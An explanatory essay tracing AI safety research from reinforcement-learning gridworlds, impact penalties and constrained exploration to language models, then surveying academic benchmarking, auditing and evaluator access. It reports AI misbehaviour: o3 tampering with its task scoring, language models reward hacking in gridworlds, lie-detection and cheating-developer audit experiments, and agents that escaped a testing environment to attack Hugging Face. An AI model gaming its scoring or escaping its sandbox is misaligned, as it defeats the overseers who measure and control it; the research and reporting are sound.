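In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned eight safety problems into simple games on grids no larger than 10 by 10. In several of the games, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each step. The researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures how well it does what they really want.

Two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score in games where the score and the reward differed. Leike and colleagues had expected this, because neither agent had any way to discover an aim that the reward left out. They meant the games as a minimum check for future methods.

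The arithmetic of a side effect is simple. Suppose a 5-step path to the goal breaks a vase and a 7-step path does not. If breaking the vase costs the agent *P* points, the two paths earn

short path: 50 − 5 − *P* = 45 − *P*

long path: 50 − 7 = 43

The agent spares the vase only if *P* is greater than 2. The right penalty depends on the length of the detour, so a penalty of 5 would protect this vase but not one that takes 6 extra steps to avoid.

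One of the original games has the same numbers but uses a box instead of the vase. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, gets a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. An agent that takes the detour and pushes the box aside gets 43 for both.

Alexander Turner of Oregon State University and his colleagues proposed a penalty that doesn't require a list of vases. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra goals, often random ones, and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them. In a simple form, the agent receives

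*R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

where *R* is the ordinary reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of extra goals. *Qᵢ* is the reward the agent could still collect for goal *i*, ∅ means doing nothing, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

If one of five extra goals needs an intact vase, breaking it might cut the reward available for that goal from 15 to 0, an average change of 3 across the five goals. With *λ* at 1, the penalty is 3 and the agent takes the long path. With *λ* at 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 and the agent breaks the vase. The designer doesn't have to mention the vase but still has to choose *λ*. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

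### Setting a limit instead of a price

For safe exploration, OpenAI researchers argued that designers should choose how much harm to accept rather than put a price on it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommended a formula that control theorists already used:

maximise *J*ᵣ(*π*) subject to *J*𝒸(*π*) ≤ *d*,

where *π* is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), *J*ᵣ is the expected reward, *J*𝒸 is the expected cost and *d* is the limit on that cost.

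In the vase example, suppose a broken vase has a cost of 1 and the agent takes the short path with probability *p*. Its expected reward is 43 + 2*p* and its expected cost is *p*. If *d* is 0.1, the best policy is to take the short path one time in ten, for an expected reward of 43.2. A fixed penalty would make the agent always break the vase if it were below 2 and never break it if it were above 2.

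Many algorithms reach the limit by adjusting the penalty during training. When OpenAI announced *Safety Gym* in 2019, it compared this to fining a self-driving car for collisions and raising the fine until collisions are rare enough. Safety Gym was a set of 18 tasks in which three simulated robots had to do jobs such as pushing a box without running into clutter. In OpenAI's tests, simple methods that adjusted the penalty did better than constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate algorithm that Achiam had helped develop.

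Ray and colleagues acknowledged the objection that constraints may only move the alignment problem elsewhere, because somebody has to define the cost and a mistake in that definition could make the agent unsafe. They replied that an agent could learn costs from people, and that a rule against hitting people would carry over to new tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. This is plausible, but they offered it as a conjecture and wrote the costs in Safety Gym by hand.

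### Learning goals from people

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley, treated alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both earn the person's reward, which the robot doesn't know at first. The paper proved that acting as she would alone may not be best for the person, because other actions could teach the robot more. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable, including one in which a robot helps a person cook without knowing the recipe, but acknowledged that real-world alignment was still far off.

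*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a more practical method. People watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model for the agent, and the method later became RLHF.

The method needed human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. In about an hour of their own time, a person could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to describe in a formula.

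Companies played a large part in most of this work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, four from Google or OpenAI and one each from Stanford and Berkeley. DeepMind built the gridworlds, OpenAI built Safety Gym, and researchers at both developed learning from human preferences. University researchers developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and attainable utility preservation. OpenAI was a non-profit until 2019, so commercial motives can't explain all of the early company work.

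### The turn to language models

OpenAI began moving its safety work to language models before GPT-3 appeared. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used human preferences to train a language model. They explained that most earlier work on learning rewards had used simulations, while people express complicated values in language. In 2021, OpenAI confirmed it had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said the company could make faster progress in areas with plenty of data.

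Neither explanation implies that anyone had solved the old safety problems. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the papers on human preferences and Safety Gym. He then helped lead the work on GPT-3 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

The original agenda also gave researchers a reason to move to language models, because it was about making the most advanced AI systems safe. In 2016, when AlphaGo had just beaten a Go champion, that meant studying reinforcement learning. By 2021 it increasingly meant studying language models. These models also made some of the old problems look easier, because a designer could ask one in plain English not to knock over a vase.

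### How large was the decline?

A limited search found no yearly count of papers or workshops on the safety of deep reinforcement learning. The available figures are only indirect evidence.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that the number of papers on reinforcement learning as a whole rose every year from 2017 to 2025, when it reached about 1,202, or 8.7 times the 2017 figure. Papers on large language models overtook them in 2024 and reached about 1,296 in 2025. However, the study suggests that some of the growth in reinforcement learning came from RLHF and training models to reason, so research on robots and game-playing agents could have fallen even as the total rose.

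Counts of safety research are less helpful. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that safety papers had increased since 2016 and that a significant portion were about safe reinforcement learning. It inferred this from words such as "control" and "explore", which also appear in other research. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) selected 72 papers on safety and risk, but they date from January 2017 to August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) covers 182 papers from a major control conference, but it counts safe reinforcement learning together with all other reinforcement learning.

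Deep reinforcement learning's share of safety research has almost certainly fallen, because the rest of the field has grown so fast. If researchers had published a steady 20 safety papers a year on it, those papers would have made up 57 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data in 2020 and 1.5 percent in 2025.

There is better evidence that companies withdrew. Delaney and colleagues sorted company safety papers from 2022 to 2024 into 11 categories. None of the categories was specifically about side effects or safe exploration, although the robustness category may have included some of this work.

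OpenAI also stopped maintaining its tools. A copy of the Safety Gym documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists the project as archived, with no updates expected. Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, a software package whose support ended after 2021. OpenAI's more general toolkit, Gym, often failed to install by the time the volunteers who later formed the Farama Foundation took it over.

Academics kept using these tools anyway. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a new method on Safety Gym because the tasks were complex and other researchers had already used them to evaluate many algorithms. In September 2026, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* still cited the Safety Gym paper.

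### Where the problems went

Research on learning goals from people became part of RLHF, where academics still work on the algorithms. Some academics also continued with the older approach. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) draws on the Berkeley work to study how a robot's values affect people's trust in it and how well they work with it.

Research on safe exploration continued under that name. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), by Ji, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University, rebuilt OpenAI's abandoned benchmark with new robots and tasks for several agents, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. *GUARD* (2023) introduced another benchmark. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), funded by a Swiss foundation and ETH Zurich's AI centre, still cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

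This field was less dependent on companies because it was much older than their interest in it. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* traces it to a 1994 paper, and the standard book on constrained decision problems dates from 1999. Engineers who build robots or control power plants also need safety limits, regardless of what interests AI companies.

Researchers also applied constraints to language models. Several academics who worked on *Safety-Gymnasium* were helping to develop Safe RLHF at the same time, in 2023. Safe RLHF trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harmfulness below a limit. This is the Safety Gym formula, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the quantity to be limited.

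Research on side effects came closest to being abandoned. Two papers that return to the problem, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), mainly build on side-effect studies from 2016 to 2021. This suggests a gap of several years, though two papers are weak evidence. Turner later moved to research on language models and joined Google DeepMind.

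### A late result from 2022

Academics were still making discoveries about deep reinforcement learning after the companies had shifted their attention elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues studied agents that kept their skills in a new situation but pursued the wrong goal.

Their best-known example used CoinRun, a video game that OpenAI had built for research. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right rather than to look for coins.

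This differs from reward hacking because the reward had no fault for the agent to exploit. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward, so the agent had no way to learn which one the designers wanted. It needed some training levels where the coin was not at the end. Without them, better reward design would not have helped.

The result soon influenced research on language models. Later in 2022, DeepMind researchers published further examples of the problem, including one with a language model. A university team can therefore learn something useful about advanced systems by studying small ones that companies no longer care about. But one paper cannot show how many academics were still doing this kind of work.

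### The old problems in new agents

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, write code and use tools, and reward hacking has reappeared. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported cases of OpenAI's o3 tampering with how its success on a task was measured. In one case, o3 wrote a program that looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated.

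Outsiders can't easily investigate the cause of such behaviour because they can't retrain a closed model. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) therefore went back to DeepMind's gridworlds. They gave four language models a text version of each grid and a list of possible moves, but did not explain the aim.

In one game, a short path crosses a tile that lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present but always lowers the hidden score. GPT-5-mini earned an average visible reward of 28 but a hidden score of 13. In another game, a boat is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth across a single arrow, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 trained for reasoning completed laps.

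A good score did not always mean that a model was safe. The same version of Qwen3 did well in a game that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, but only because it mistook the tile that switched it off for an object to collect.

These results are harder to interpret because the researchers did not tell the models the aim. A model that takes a shortcut nobody has forbidden may have misunderstood the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told another version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. They point out that this was still far below the 48 that the reasoning version scored without being told. But the 31-point gain suggests that unclear instructions explained much of the weaker version's failure.

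Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Before training, these models did badly on both scores and showed no such gap. In the supervisor game, the better training runs of the model with 7 billion weights reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The largest model reached about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap narrowed at the largest size, but by these figures it was about 15 points for both models.

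The hidden score was higher for the larger model, so reinforcement learning did not simply make models less safe. In the boat game, however, models of both sizes earned a visible reward of about 22 by going back and forth, and their hidden score ended near zero. A longer memory, more detailed feedback on individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem in the games where Çağatan and Zhao tried them.

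This study used the old tests but not the old remedies, such as impact penalties or cost limits. Other new papers use more of the earlier work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds directly on attainable utility preservation, whose main weakness was that somebody had to guess how strong the penalty should be. It replaces the fixed penalty strength *λ* with one that adjusts as the agent acts, to keep the rate of violations within a guaranteed limit.

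*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* uses five of the gridworlds alongside realistic tasks with similar dangers, such as moving a database. The agent's instructions never mention safety, so it learns from experience what to avoid. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites the early research on irreversible actions and points out that researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for such risks instead of training the agents to avoid them.

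### How far did companies cause the change?

Companies made the older research less attractive, partly by dropping support for the software and moving well-known researchers to other projects. In 2019, OpenAI ended its Safety Gym announcement by inviting people who wanted to work on safe exploration to apply for jobs. A doctoral student who chose the subject that year could reasonably have expected to continue it at OpenAI, but two years later, a student who wanted to work there had good reason to choose language models.

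The compute gap is a less convincing explanation. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the use of words about compute grew faster in companies' abstracts than in academic ones, especially in fields such as robotics and reinforcement learning. But an ordinary computer can run a gridworld with a simple agent, so academics did not need a large cluster to study side effects. If computing costs had been their main concern, they would have had more reason to stay with these problems than to take up language models.

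Academics also had scientific reasons to switch. Safety researchers want to study the systems most likely to cause harm, and many would probably have turned to language models even if a university had built GPT-3. Companies influenced this choice by making language models capable and widely used, which is different from steering academics through money or jobs.

A study could separate these causes by tracking everyone who published on safe reinforcement learning between 2018 and 2020. If company priorities were decisive, academics with company co-authors or internships should have left the subject sooner than similar academics without them. If language models were simply more interesting or important, both groups should have left at about the same rate.

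Cost may matter more from now on because the agents are now language models, even though the grids are as small as they were in 2017. Çağatan and Zhao ran out of budget before their largest model had finished training on the supervisor and boat games.

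## Have academics turned to testing and auditing company models?

Researchers publish many more tests of language models than they did before ChatGPT, and many of these tests come from universities. Nobody seems to have counted these papers by both year and sector, so it is unclear whether academics have turned to testing more than company researchers have. Testing a finished model costs far less than training one, so universities can more easily afford it. But how much testers can find out depends on how much access the developer gives them.

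### The growth in testing

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a classifier and a language model to find arXiv papers that introduced or substantially updated a benchmark for language models. Wang found 160 from 2022, 861 from 2023, 2,735 from 2024, 5,277 from 2025 and 5,734 from the first eight months of 2026. A check of 100 of these papers confirmed that 99 qualified, so the search included few by mistake. It may have missed many others, because it skipped any paper whose abstract didn't make clear whether it qualified.

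Part of this growth comes from the general boom in language model research. But testing also seems to have grown relative to other work. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that benchmark papers made up a rising share of its sample, and that this share rose faster after 2022.

There is much less evidence on who writes these papers, and it is older. *Revealing Trends in Datasets from the 2022 ACL and EMNLP Conferences* (2024) found 43 dataset papers with both academic and company authors, but only 20 whose authors all came from a single academic institution. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* examined 100 papers from one of the same conferences and found that companies also focused on new datasets, perhaps because they could better afford to collect and label the data.

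Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, ranked institutions by their links to benchmarks and benchmark authors. Google and Microsoft came first, followed by Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Six of the top ten were universities.

Google's lead may be partly an error. The study used Google's Gemini model to identify each author's employer. Google had links to about 420 authors and benchmarks, while one benchmark, BIG-bench, had about 450 links. BIG-bench was a Google-led project with authors from more than 100 institutions, so Gemini may have wrongly listed many of them as Google employees.

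The study's figures on concentration also conflict. It puts the leading institution's share of all influence over benchmarks at 31 percent and the Herfindahl index at only 0.042. That index is the sum of the squares of all the shares, so a 31 percent share alone would make it at least 0.096.

Most benchmark papers compare models on a task rather than audit a particular system. Neither Wang nor Cebrian and colleagues counted audits, so the best evidence about audits comes from individual cases.

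### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Academics audited company products before language models became dominant. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

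Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the first audit improved a great deal, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, still had error rates like those in the first audit. This is fairly good evidence that the audit pushed companies to act, but it is not conclusive. Amazon and Kairos may have improved too, from an even worse start, and the audited companies could have tuned their programs to do well on these particular photographs.

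*Gender Shades* was cheap to carry out because Buolamwini and Gebru needed only to send photographs to each program and read the answers. But the team was not purely academic, since one of the two was a Microsoft employee.

### Testing many models at once

Testing language models costs more because they have so many uses. In 2022, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, known as HELM. They tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core kinds of task, such as answering questions and summarising news. Where possible, they measured seven qualities for each task, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity.

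Earlier evaluations shared so few tasks that developers' results were hard to compare. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on about 18 percent of the core tasks, and HELM raised this to 96 percent. Running HELM took about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 GPU hours for open ones. A student with four GPUs would need almost seven months for the open models alone. Three of the models were closed to the public, so the Stanford team could test them only because their developers agreed.

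Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which began at Berkeley, ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that companies often cite when they release a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies had an advantage in the Arena ranking because they could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4. Google also received an estimated 19.2 percent of the Arena's data, and OpenAI received 20.4 percent. In one experiment, training on a limited amount of this data improved a model's score by up to 112 percent on a test with similar questions.

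Private testing can raise a score even if no version is better than the rest. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that can submit only one version doesn't get this advantage.

Researchers at Cohere led this study with co-authors from several universities. Cohere had a commercial interest in the result because its own models are on the leaderboard, and the Arena's operators disputed parts of the study. Company researchers helped expose a weakness in a test that academics had created.

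### What testers can learn from each kind of access

Testers with more access can answer more questions about a model. The table lists six kinds of access, which developers can combine.

| Access | What a tester can do | What usually remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Measure how often the model fails on chosen questions | Very rare failures, and the cause of any failure |
| Output probabilities | See how close the model came to giving another answer | Why it preferred one answer |
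| Fine-tuning | Check whether a little more training brings back suppressed behaviour | Where the behaviour came from |
| Weights | Search systematically for inputs that cause failures, and examine or change the network | Which training data caused the failures |
| Training records | Trace a fault to its source, and check whether the model had seen the test questions | How often the fault affects users |
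| Usage logs | Count failures in real conversations | Effects on people outside the conversation |

Researchers who can only query a model can prove that it has a fault, but they can't rule one out. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. At that rate, a chatbot that has 10 million similar conversations a day would fail about 30,000 times daily.

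Seeing a model's output probabilities can save testers many queries. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering "yes" when it should say "no", a tester can read that figure from a single response instead of asking thousands of times. This works less well for long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous advice in very many ways.

Fine-tuning can show whether a safety measure is superficial. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison. If 50 harmless-looking training examples are enough to make it answer, the developer has probably hidden the knowledge without removing it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

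In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need to do more than query a model. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access includes the weights, and "outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor with the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies could limit leaks by having auditors work on secure premises, or by letting them run white-box tests without downloading the model.

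*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasises the advantages of black-box access, which it calls the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a system produces evidence about it directly, whereas a company's documentation may be incomplete or wrong. Queries also expose fewer trade secrets, and the same test works on models with very different designs. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum access may not be enough for every purpose.

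Even simple queries can give unreliable results. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. An overloaded service may also switch to a weaker version without notice. A student who compares answers collected on different days may therefore be comparing two different models.

Researchers can't measure some effects of AI by studying a model, even if they have its weights. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that outsiders need developers' records to study energy use, costs and the working conditions of the people who label data. Only about 8 percent of the developer reports they examined covered these working conditions, and outside researchers could do little to supply the missing information.

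### An experiment on what auditors need

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford tried to measure how much extra access improves an audit. They simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, the small neural network that performed the audit.

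The first audit estimated how differently a model treats two groups. Goyal and colleagues defined this gap as

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0]|,

where *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for person *x*, E is the average and *A* marks the person's group. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and tested how accurately a probe could estimate them.

More queries and larger probes helped much more than access to the model's internals. This makes sense because the gap between groups depends only on the model's outputs, so seeing the weights would not make up for a small sample. Suppose a hiring model approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 from each, it is about 1 point.

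The second audit tested whether an auditor could catch a cheating developer. In the simulation, the auditor asked about one input and the developer secretly returned the model's answer to another. An auditor who saw only the final answer did no better than chance, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Access to the model's raw score raised the auditor's score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.7.

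The third audit tested whether probes could detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. Access to one hidden layer raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and further layers added very little. The probes scored 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, and 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. More data can therefore make up for much of the missing access, though usually not all of it.

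The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Some did no better than chance when a model lied by choosing a different answer under pressure. An auditor who trained a probe on one kind of lie could easily mistake a deceptive model for an honest one.

These results apply to rather simple audits. The classifiers had only five input features, and "compute" meant the size of a probe with at most 200,000 weights. An audit that needs millions of answers from a large model could depend much more on computing power. The contour plots also show the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, which makes the audits look more successful than they typically were.

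Goyal and colleagues studied auditing methods and did not audit a company's product. Their experiment on lies needed models with public weights, because with most closed models they could have seen only the text of the answers or, at best, some output probabilities. Academics without special access can do this kind of work, but they have to hope that the results carry over to the closed models that most people use.

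### How much access developers give

Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface for sending queries, the most common form of release, according to Stanford HAI. They did not release the training code for 80 of the 95, which Stanford HAI warns makes it harder to audit models and check claims about their safety.

Companies have also become less open since 2024 on a broader measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about topics such as training data, testing and use. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

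The fall since 2024 may not all reflect greater secrecy, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions and added companies that usually disclose little. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the compute and energy it had used for training, but it stopped doing so in 2025.

University researchers do most of the work on the index, and it has had some influence on companies. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company published new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. The later decline suggests this kind of pressure doesn't necessarily last.

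Some of the questions cover whether a company discloses how it gives outside researchers free credits or special access, and its policy on legal action against people who test its models in good faith. A company can disclose how it provides credits and access but still give researchers very little help. OpenAI's access programme, for example, has offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits, a small fraction of what HELM spent on commercial models.

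Researchers who test company models also risk losing their accounts or, in principle, being sued. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, for example, a researcher has to ask it to, which may break the company's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments for companies. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they act in good faith and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from closure.

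Longpre and colleagues object to a company deciding what counts as good faith at its "sole discretion", as they say Meta and Anthropic did at the time. With that discretion, a company embarrassed by a finding could withdraw its protection just when the researcher needed it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, extended the idea. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about more than security, and a central body to pass reports on to every affected developer. The central body matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models. If a student finds a prompt that makes one chatbot reveal private data, the developers of other chatbots may need to know too.

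### Who does the independent work now?

Reuel and colleagues compared what developers and outsiders publish about seven social effects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described in enough detail to understand properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

Part of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues found the reports. They searched for outside papers that evaluated a particular effect, so papers that ignored it would not have appeared. They included developers' reports whether or not those reports mentioned the effect. The comparison also doesn't separate universities from other outsiders.

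Interviews with people who develop models help explain why companies leave some subjects out. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental effects because the subject could make them look bad. Ten interviews are limited evidence, but they give academics a good reason to study these effects themselves.

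A different group of organisations tests whether models have dangerous capabilities or work against their developers. It includes non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. These organisations often work with developers and can get access that most professors cannot, but in return they have to negotiate what they may examine and publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that even these evaluators typically receive limited access, information and time.

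Such access can be limited, as it was in the investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

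A university team would probably have learned far less, because the crucial evidence was in OpenAI's internal records. But an investigator who depends on the company for access may be reluctant to upset it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this relationship as lopsided, with possible conflicts of interest for the evaluators.

### The pledges on embedded evaluators

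In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise, and later that month six large companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside evaluation.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not ask to approve the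 full text.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. Apollo can publish two reports, and OpenAI may remove confidential information from them but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

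The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they give evaluators far less than the employee-like access Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules.

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

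None of these four organisations is a university, and neither is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded work fits universities poorly in some ways. A doctoral student who spends four months inside OpenAI may be unable to publish what she learns, and her supervisor cannot easily leave the university to join her. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence. Academics are mostly outside auditors.

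### What the law requires

Laws could make access depend less on a company's goodwill. Goyal and colleagues cite recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union that require audits or related assessments, and a proposal in the US Congress to require audits of frontier developers.

Existing rules leave large gaps. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger this duty, partly because the law generally covers only a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* therefore proposes access levels to match the code's different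 requirements.

A company that must by law hire an auditor will probably prefer a firm that can sign a contract, meet a deadline and keep secrets, so audit laws do not automatically create work for universities. Academics may contribute more by designing the tests that those firms use and checking whether the tests work.

### Does testing suit academics?

Testing company models gives academics a useful role that depends on their independence. A professor with a permanent post can publish an unfavourable result without losing a client, though company grants may complicate this. Academics can also study harms that developers have little reason to measure. *Gender Shades* shows that a small team with only query access can find a serious fault and probably help get it fixed.

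Academic tests are harder to keep independent of companies when they rely on a company's model to judge answers. Wang found that language models judged answers in 40 percent of benchmark papers in the first eight months of 2026, up from 26 percent in the same months of 2024. The share using human judges fell from 10 to 5 percent. Wang doesn't report which models did the judging, but if a university uses GPT to score Claude's honesty, the score will miss any dishonesty that GPT fails to recognize.

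Companies also set much of the timetable for academics who test their models. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, about one every 19 days. At that rate, a student who tested its newest model in January and presented the paper in December would have seen about 17 more released in between. She could repeat the test on newer models, but reviewers rarely reward repeated versions of the same paper.

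Audit results can go out of date because companies improve their products, as the original *Gender Shades* figures did within about a year. Other results become irrelevant because the company has replaced the model, whether or not anyone fixed the fault. Once a company withdraws a closed model completely, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment or use a better method to find out what went wrong.

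Test methods can outlast the results they produce. DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds were still useful in 2026, although the agents first tested in them were long obsolete. A good theory of when a test predicts real-world behaviour would last even longer, and researchers badly need one. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, told NPR that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Academics can work on that problem with open-weight models, without waiting for a company's next release.

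## Have public computing and grants widened academic choice?

If academics avoid some questions because computing costs too much, free computing should lead some of them to take up those questions. Several governments now give researchers time on large computers, and other programmes pay for research on alignment. Both have supported many projects, but nobody seems to have checked whether the recipients changed what they study.

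### Public computing in late 2026

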